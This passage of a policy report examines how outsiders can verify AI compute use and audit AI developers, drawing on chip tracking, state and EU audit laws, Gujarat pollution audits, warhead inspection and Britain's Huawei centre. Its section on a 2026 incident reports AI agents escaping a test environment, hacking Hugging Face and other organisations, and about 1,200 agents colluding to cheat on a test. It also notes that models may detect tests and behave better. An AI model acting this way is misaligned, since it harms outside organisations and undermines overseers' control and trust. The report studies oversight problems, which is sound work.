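| Method | What people have built or tested | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hour accounting | Inspectors could count chips with existing methods | A reliable way to confirm what the chips did |
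| Repeating declared work | Researchers have published methods for checking training records | A data centre that both sides trust, and better tests for false records |
| Attestation by the chip | Confidential computing is on sale, and a UK pilot has used it | Versions that can withstand a hostile government |
| flexHEG | Published designs | A finished device and a supply chain that rivals accept |
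| Traffic fingerprinting | A published design that uses some existing components, such as optical splitters | A demonstration device |
| Power metering | Laboratory tests on A100 chips, using the chips' own counters | Tests with a separate meter and on a whole data centre |

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years. Two years later, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant monitoring needed to trust readings from inside a chip did not yet exist.

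### When the buyer distrusts the chipmaker

Operators can also distrust the hardware that is supposed to prove their honesty, particularly when a foreign company makes it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged back doors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator noted that American lawmakers were calling for advanced chips to include location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or could be controlled remotely.

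The regulator published no technical evidence for the allegation, but Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, because a company would deny having a back door whether or not it had one. Chinese engineers could test an H20 for suspicious behaviour, but they couldn't examine each of its tens of billions of transistors to prove that it had no back door.

The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 to help stop people smuggling AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would allow tracking a chip by inspecting the facility, accepting a company's attestation (here the company's assurance, not a statement signed by a device), or having the chip answer an electronic signal, or "ping".

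A server can limit how far away a chip could be by timing its reply to a ping, because nothing travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. The signal has to travel both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives within that time can be at most about 100 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip appear further away than it is, but not closer. The verifier still has to trust that the reply came from that chip, which depends on the chip's private key remaining secret.

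In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in the bill and said that Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about it.

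If Foster's account is right, Nvidia would have pleased the Act's supporters in Washington by saying publicly that it could track its chips, but it would also have made the Chinese regulator's suspicions seem more plausible. The statement would not have proved that the H20 contained a tracker, since Nvidia could have had the ability to build one without using it.

Nvidia has since moved towards tracking, announcing on 30 November 2026 that it would expand its export-control programmes to strengthen oversight of how customers buy, use and access its technology. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software.

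The software is further along than most of the methods above. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server data and signal delays to judge whether they are where they should be. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not always from the Malaysian state of Johor, which is across a narrow strait.

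American officials who rely on Fleet Intelligence have to trust both the cloud company that installs it and Nvidia, which profits from selling the chips. The software can report only on chips connected to it, so officials would need a list of every chip sold to notice which ones had never reported. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it over the internet.

A signed message from a chip in Malaysia gives an American official evidence that nobody has smuggled the chip to China, but a Malaysian official may also see it as evidence that a foreign supplier's software is reporting from inside a local data centre. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that Fleet Intelligence can track chips for US government audits. That makes it more useful to the US government but gives other governments more reason to worry about it.

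Nvidia could reduce the second government's concern by offering a tool that can report a chip's location but can't switch the chip off, since this would give a foreign government less power. Buyers would need a way to confirm this limit, such as published code and a splitter that let them read every message to and from the chip. Even then, they would have to trust that the hardware contained no other means of remote access.

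Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026, he acknowledged in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. The admission is credible partly because it was against the company's interest. It also shows why American lawmakers wanted a check that didn't depend on the supplier's assurances.

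Shortly before that hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a significant endorsement. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, so Scott's was the last approval needed. As of 4 December the Act was not yet law, and Congress still had to publish and pass the defence bill.

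If it passes, the Act will direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. The three methods in the earlier draft would depend on different parties. A company's attestation is self-reporting, so it would add little assurance if officials already suspected that company. A ping would rely mainly on Nvidia and the security of its chips. An inspection would let an outsider see the servers, but only if the country hosting them let the inspector in.

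## What can an AI audit establish when the company supplies the evidence?

In an AI audit, outsiders examine a developer's models or safety practices and report what they find. Counting chips can show how much computing a developer did, but not whether its newest model could help someone build a weapon or whether staff follow the company's safety rules. An auditor needs access to the model, the test records and the staff to find that out, and the company controls that access.

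An auditor can rerun tests, read transcripts and judge whether the company's conclusions follow from its data, but it usually can't confirm that the company has handed over everything important.

### Who decides what the auditor sees

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain. To estimate the worst that could happen, it developed a method of retraining a model to maximise dangerous skills in biology, chemistry and hacking. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the method. OpenAI initially gave it an early draft of a paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a different model, o4-mini. METR could judge from these whether the method made sense. It did not assess everything gpt-oss could do, or whether OpenAI should release it.

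The company also chooses which version of a model to provide. If the auditor keeps a hash of the model file, anyone can later check whether a downloadable model is the one the auditor tested. But most people use the leading models over the internet and never see the file, so someone would have to inspect the company's servers to confirm which model is running. Even the audited model can behave differently in use, because companies add instructions and filters.

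The choice of tests also limits what an audit can establish. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, another OpenAI model, covered only the risk of catastrophe from a model acting autonomously. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, it left out misuse, persuasion and help with weapons. A reader who learns only that "METR tested GPT-5" could easily assume that the tests covered much more. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the report before publication, which was not METR's usual practice.

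Auditors can write their own tests, but a company might prepare for those too. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker that programmed diesel engines to pollute less when they detected an emissions test. An AI model may also detect a test without being programmed to, and then behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Most of the public sees an audit's results only in a model card or system card, which the company writes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outsiders' work when it uses non-public information. Readers may be unable to tell whether a bad result was softened or withheld.

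### What outsiders could have known in the summer of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as running programs) had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after leaving a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and, The Decoder reported, contacted the FBI.

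OpenAI's first account left a lot out. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who heads the research centre CSET, as saying that OpenAI "should share far more details". OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It revealed that an internal team had noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how serious the problem was. A security alert on 19 July led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's models to Hugging Face the next day.

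OpenAI's disclosure prompted its rival Anthropic to check its own records, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked outside organisations (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026).

The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic had missed them for about three months. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three breached organizations had not noticed, while GovTech reports that none had.

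Even without OpenAI's disclosure, outsiders would have known that some agent had attacked Hugging Face, and investigators might eventually have traced it. But the public would probably have learned nothing about what Anthropic disclosed if the company had not reported it.

An ordinary audit would have been unlikely to find Anthropic's cases. Suppose that each incident happened in a single test run and that an auditor read 1,000 of the 141,000 runs, chosen at random. The chance of seeing at least one incident is about

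1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,000)³ ≈ 2%

The auditor would need to read roughly 89,000 runs to have a 95% chance of detecting a problem. An AI agent can do serious harm in a single run, whereas an election forger usually has to alter many forms. A computer search of every run for signs of internet access would work much better than reading a sample, and Anthropic's own review looked for those signs. An auditor could run the same search, but would have to trust the company to supply complete records.

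Auditing only the products that OpenAI sells would not have helped either, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, according to METR's account in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) describes this as the period that "OpenAI defined as in-scope".

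After the visit, OpenAI was no longer the only source for what its agents had done. The investigators discovered that about 1,200 agents had helped one another cheat on a test, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, the first signs appeared in May, and agents were still active inside its network on 19 July. The METR investigation was about the models' behaviour, so it was not designed to establish why the warning in May went no further. To learn that, an investigator would need to interview the team that saw the warning and the managers who didn't act on it. A company that chooses the interviewees can leave those people out.

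METR stated that "we did not take payment from OpenAI for this independent assessment", as quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The lack of payment removes one reason to be lenient with OpenAI, but an unpaid investigator still needs the company's permission to investigate again.

METR also stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where METR's report noted otherwise. Readers can therefore rely on METR rather than OpenAI to judge the deleted passages. But METR can't vouch for records that OpenAI never showed the investigators.

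### How much credit does disclosure deserve?

Admitting an embarrassing failure is some evidence that a company is honest, but OpenAI's admission is fairly weak evidence because Hugging Face had announced the break-in and contacted the FBI by 21 July. A less honest company that expected to be caught might also have confessed. OpenAI's later admission that staff had seen signs in May is better evidence, because outsiders were unlikely to discover that.

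Anthropic's disclosure is even more persuasive, because few if any people outside the company knew about the three incidents, and Anthropic could have avoided finding them by not looking. But it also had some selfish reasons to come forward. An employee might have leaked the findings, and admitting a problem early usually looks better than admitting it late.

Yet both cases show how much outsiders depend on a company's willingness to look for incidents and report what it finds. Anthropic searched its records only after a competitor's announcement. Before that, it could have told an auditor in good faith that it knew of no such incident.

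The disclosures also provide no information about developers that have announced no incidents. Such a developer may have had no incidents, not checked for them, or chosen not to disclose them. Outsiders can't treat its silence as evidence against it, because they don't know whether it has anything to disclose.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, rely mainly on developers to publish their own safety rules and report serious incidents. Neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law does require an audit, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls its most significant departure from the other two laws.

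Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rules to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028 each must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies.

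The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. But auditors know that a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire somebody else the next year.

Under the Act, the auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or specify who decides what is necessary when the auditor and developer disagree.

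Since the developer writes the framework, an auditor could truthfully report that the developer complies with weak rules. The Act reduces this problem a little by listing ten subjects that the framework must cover, including risks from models the developer uses only internally. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. State officials can also request the report, but the developer may redact their copy.

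A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. Honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines, which apply to developers and not to an auditor who signs a false report.

The Act might not have forced either company to disclose what happened in 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most of the definition covers only incidents involving death, injury or enormous damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's incident might qualify, but Anthropic's would be harder to fit unless its models had deceived the company. The 72 hours also begin only when the developer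 learns the relevant facts, and Anthropic did not know them until July.

Employees can supply evidence that the company didn't select. Illinois requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and lets staff who handle safety incidents use a state hotline. California also protects whistleblowers, and employees there can sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's Act has no such provisions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

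| | Who selects and pays the checker | Access the law guarantees | After a refusal or false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No audit required | None for outside auditors | The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million |
| New York, from 2027 | No audit required | None for outside auditors | The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | The developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
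| European Union, since August 2026 | The European Commission | Documents, information and the model itself, when the Commission demands them | The Commission can fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, 3% is $600 million. The maximum first fine in Illinois is $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue, so the threat to the company's reputation probably matters more than the fine.

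### The European Commission's first test

The European Commission can demand evidence without waiting for a developer to hire an auditor. Before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said information requests "and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", as Pisonero Hernández reported. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to test a model and fine a company that refuses access or supplies misleading information.

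This removes the problem of a company paying its own checker, but the Commission still has to know what to ask for. Its AI Office is small, with 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

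OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

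The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. But MLex (2026) points out that the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agents reached other companies' systems. The companies could reply that nobody planned a real-world test, and that an accident doesn't turn a laboratory experiment into one.

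People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers this. The exemption may also protect some of the models involved better than others, because OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol separately from its "pre-release" model.

The outcome will affect what the Commission can learn about future incidents. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If testing is exempt, a developer could argue that this duty doesn't cover a model that escapes before release, and the Commission would again depend on voluntary disclosure.

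### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Other industries have also let companies hire their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

From 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had to submit an annual audit. Each factory hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

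Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely read them.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

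- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

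The researchers also arranged backchecks at some of the factories that still hired their own auditors, to measure honesty under the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from choosing more honest firms.

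Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations when the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone, for example, wouldn't stop a factory from bribing its auditor. The researchers found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but that evidence did not come from random assignment.

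### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old system was much like the one Illinois will introduce. In both, the company picks and pays its auditor, and the law tries to control the resulting conflict of interest. Illinois forbids payments that depend on the findings, but it has no random assignment, central fund, backchecks or accuracy bonus, and it does not limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client.

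Backchecks could work well for some AI tests. Unlike wastewater, which changes from week to week, a stored model file stays the same, so a second team could repeat a test on exactly the same model. Because models don't always give the same answer twice, the team would need to compare results over many attempts. An opinion, for example about whether a company's safety managers have enough authority, would be much harder to backcheck.

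Random assignment is harder in a small industry. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. If only three firms could audit a leading AI developer, each would expect to be assigned the same developer again, and the developer could try to stay on good terms with all three. Someone would also have to assign the auditors and manage the money, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

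The regulator's power to shut the factories down gave them another reason to respond. A truthful AI audit might change less if the worst legal consequence is a $1 million fine. The experiment also did not measure whether people living near the factories trusted the new reports, so it is evidence about accuracy and pollution but not about public confidence.

### Grading how far an audit can be trusted

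Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). He and his colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much an audit relies on the company.

Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. At level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so by this scale no current audit can rule out serious deception by the company, which would require level 4.

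The deeper access would include the inside of the models, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, management records and interviews with staff. Auditors could then check these sources against each other. For example, if a company claims it has no unreleased model stronger than the one on sale, an auditor could look for a large block of computing time that the declared projects don't explain.

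The proposal also calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties, and for a waiting period when people move between AI companies and audit firms. It suggests a body to oversee the auditors, like the one for American accounting firms, and calls for research into alternatives to companies paying for their own audits.

Some of its many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they have a stake in the idea. AVERI accepts free use of leading developers' models but no cash from them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It has received donations from employees of AI companies, The Decoder reported. Brundage sees the donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability, but someone who distrusts the whole industry may see a conflict of interest.

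Developers have some good reasons to resist deeper access. Each person who can open a model file is someone a thief could bribe or hack, and a detailed report on a security failure could help the next attacker. Training methods are trade secrets, and an auditor may later work for a competitor. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this information should stay confidential. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it. An auditor who relies on such a summary has to trust whoever chose the AI system and the documents it read.

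Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. AVERI was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, which is a lot for a charity but not for a company with billions in revenue. Time may be a bigger problem, since Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. They propose automatic monitoring between full audits, which would require a company to give outsiders a permanent connection to some of its systems.

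Someone also has to decide when secrecy is a legitimate reason to withhold evidence. Judges decided this for Kenya's election servers, but in Illinois the developer will decide what to redact from the audit report, and the attorney general may have to challenge the redactions without having seen the missing passages.

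## How could AI inspection convince people who distrust the operator?

An inspection can satisfy a regulator and still fail to convince a rival government or the public, because each accepts different evidence. A regulator can demand documents, question staff and keep the answers confidential, so it can act on evidence it could never publish. A rival government won't rely on another country's regulator. It has to assume that a well-funded and skilled state may be trying to deceive it, which is why Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide violations. The rival government will want its own scientists to examine the equipment, though the other side won't show them its models or data. Most people see none of the evidence and hear the verdict from someone else.

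Some measures reassure the public but are worthless to an expert. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) discusses measures that look like security but provide little of it. They are easy to negotiate, give national leaders photo opportunities, and can calm people while officials develop better measures. A picture of foreign inspectors walking past racks of AI chips could do all of that. But it would raise trust equally whether or not the operator was honest, so it is useful only if real checks follow.

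Governments have faced the problem of inspecting something controlled by a party they distrust. Scientists have designed ways to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, and Britain began examining telephone-network equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei in 2010.

### Inspecting a warhead without seeing inside it

Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle 100 warheads, and foreign inspectors want to confirm that each sealed container holds a real warhead and not scrap metal. They could check with a radiation detector, but its full readings would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. Engineers therefore put the detector behind an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that shows the inspectors only an agreed result, such as a green light if the container holds more than a certain amount of plutonium.

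Tolk (2007) explains in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that the inspectors must know that the displayed result is authentic, and the host country must know that no secret gets out. Specialists call the inspectors' check authentication and the host's check certification.

The two checks conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. The host could use that last turn to add a hidden switch that turns the light green for an empty container, and the inspectors could use it to add a hidden memory that records the design.

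MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a way around this. The two sides design the device together and use only parts that both understand. The host examines several identical copies and approves them all. The inspectors then pick one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home and dismantle. The copies they take home have never measured a warhead, so they contain no secrets.

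The host could rig some of the copies, but it doesn't know which ones the inspectors will pick. Suppose there are ten copies and the host rigs *k* of them. To get away with it, the host needs the inspectors to use a rigged copy and take home an honest one. The chance of that is

(*k* ÷ 10) × ((10 − *k*) ÷ 9)

The host does best by rigging five copies, which gives it a 28% chance of success. If the inspectors take home three copies, the host's best chance falls to 13%. These figures assume that dismantling a rigged copy always reveals the tampering.

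MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive. The inspectors have to protect their chosen copy inside a building the host controls, so they depend on seals that show tampering. Testing the device on site is also difficult because it would require kilograms of the host's nuclear material, and the inspectors would struggle to insert a test sample without the host knowing which one it was.

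The same approach could work for the meters and network devices that a verifier wants to install in a data centre. The operator could approve ten identical devices, and the verifier could choose which to install and which to take apart. The approach is harder to apply to AI chips because, according to Baker and colleagues, checking that a scanned chip matches its published design is still a research problem.

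Under most warhead inspection treaties, each country also inspects the other, so a host that abuses its position can expect the same treatment when it sends its own inspectors. Two governments inspecting each other's data centres would have the same reason to behave fairly. A regulator inspecting an AI company would not, because the company does not inspect it in return.

### A test that reveals only a match

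Scientists at Princeton designed a warhead test in which the detectors never display the secret readings. They based it on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* explains that neutrons would pass through the warhead under inspection and through a reference warhead, and detectors would count those that came out. Before the test, the host would load each detector with a "negative" of the pattern the host expects from a real warhead.

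For example, suppose 600 neutrons should reach a certain spot behind a real warhead. The host loads 400 counts there in advance, so the total comes to 1,000. It chooses the preloaded counts for every other spot so that those totals are also 1,000, and the inspectors see a uniform picture that reveals nothing about the design. A fake that let 700 neutrons through would produce 1,100 at that spot and stand out.

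The host might try to hide the fake by loading 300 counts into its detector. But the inspectors decide at random, just before the test, which detector goes with which object. If the altered detector is placed behind the reference warhead, it will show 900. The host has a one in two chance of escaping detection in one test, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance if the inspectors repeat the test ten times with fresh detectors.

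The inspectors still need another reason to believe that the reference warhead is real, such as having picked it themselves from missiles ready for launch. They also depend on detectors that the host has filled with secret numbers. R&D World describes a later system called CONFIDANTE, which lets the inspectors take the measurement themselves in real time without access to the warhead's design.

An AI inspection could also aim to reveal only whether two things match, such as the model that customers use and the one that passed a safety test. This would protect the developer's secrets, but somebody would still have to judge whether the tested model was safe.

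### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain's experience with Huawei is closer to an AI audit, because a company's complicated software was under suspicion for many years. In 2005 the British telecoms company BT chose Huawei as a supplier for its new national network. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned and fully funded the centre, according to ISPreview's *UK Intelligence Committee Raises Security Fears over BT and Chinese Kit* (2013). Verdict quoted one explanation for this arrangement, which was that owning the centre protected Huawei's intellectual property.

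In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely "either to provide, or to be seen to be providing" enough assurance, as Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"* reported. The committee wanted employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, to staff Huawei's centre, or at least much stronger oversight.

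An oversight board for the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) began work in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes the safeguards. HCSEC staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. HCSEC sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, but in 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details of a serious flaw so that Britain could deal with it first.

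About 40 specialists examined the equipment and its source code. They also had to confirm that British networks were running that same code, so they compared the program built from the source code with the one Huawei delivered, a check called binary equivalence. By the end of 2019 the centre had done this for eight versions of Huawei's products. Each check was a special project, because Huawei's normal process didn't reliably produce programs that matched. The centre also had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station, because the four British phone companies weren't all using the same version.

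In its *2016 Annual Report*, the board advised that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later it could offer "only limited assurance", and it reached the same conclusion in its 2020 report. The centre kept finding serious flaws, and when Huawei fixed one set in 2019, it introduced another major problem. The NCSC attributed the flaws to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

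A centre that Huawei owned and paid for criticised Huawei severely, which suggests that the centre was independent. The criticism is weaker evidence that the centre would have found a deliberate back door, because a saboteur would have hidden it carefully.

The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year. But the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) lists several exclusions from the audit, including the quality of the technical testing, access to the centre's computers, and whether the whole arrangement was sensible. The board also disclosed, without giving details, that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

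The government decided Huawei's future largely on other grounds. In January 2020 it barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and capped its share of the rest at 35%, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In July it reversed that decision and ordered phone companies to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The oversight board had no input into either decision.

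New American sanctions had come into force in between. The NCSC concluded that the sanctions would force Huawei to redesign its products using untested tools, and that gaining confidence in the results "may be impossible". They also threatened to stop Huawei from sending products to its own evaluation centre. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* attributes the reversal more to the sanctions than to any new view of technical security.

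In October 2022 the government gave its legal reasons in a *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003*. It cited the board's findings on poor quality, so the inspections had some influence. But the government also argued that the Chinese state could compel Huawei or its employees to act against Britain. Inspecting a company's current software cannot show what a government will later order that company to do.

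The board's work was supposed to reassure ministers, Parliament and "ultimately the general public", but its annual reports stopped appearing after 2021, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since replaced the board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements". Ministers may still get the evidence they need, but the public can no longer read it.

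### Six rules for an inspection

These cases, together with the elections, suggest six rules for inspecting AI companies and data centres. Each has a cost.

The operator should lock in its records before anyone knows which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could alter just those records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport", a chain of cryptographic commitments covering each warhead's life, which the other side can challenge by demanding proof about selected entries. A data centre could keep a similar chain for each training run. But it would have to store a huge amount of sensitive data to answer possible challenges, and a thief could steal any of it.

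An outsider should hold an independent copy of the records, as Ghana's political parties did in 2024. An AI verifier usually can't keep the data itself, but it can keep fingerprints of network traffic or readings from its own power meter. Somebody must pay to install and guard the recording equipment, and the operator needs to be sure it doesn't leak secrets.

The rules should define exceptions in advance, and the operator should document each one when it happens. Nigeria's new law excuses officials after a "communication failure" but doesn't define the term. The Huawei centre's auditors could count late equipment deliveries only because the centre had written deadlines. They reported that in 2020 Huawei was late on six of nine hardware requests, and the board accepted the delays because they had not affected the centre's work. A strict definition will sometimes penalise an honest operator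 for an unforeseen accident, though.

Refusing access should have a consequence that everyone knows beforehand. In 2017, Kenya's Supreme Court drew its conclusions only after the electoral commission had defied its order to give access. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could include a presumption that a party refusing to cooperate has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. But some operators will have good reasons for secrecy, so a neutral person has to judge those reasons quickly.

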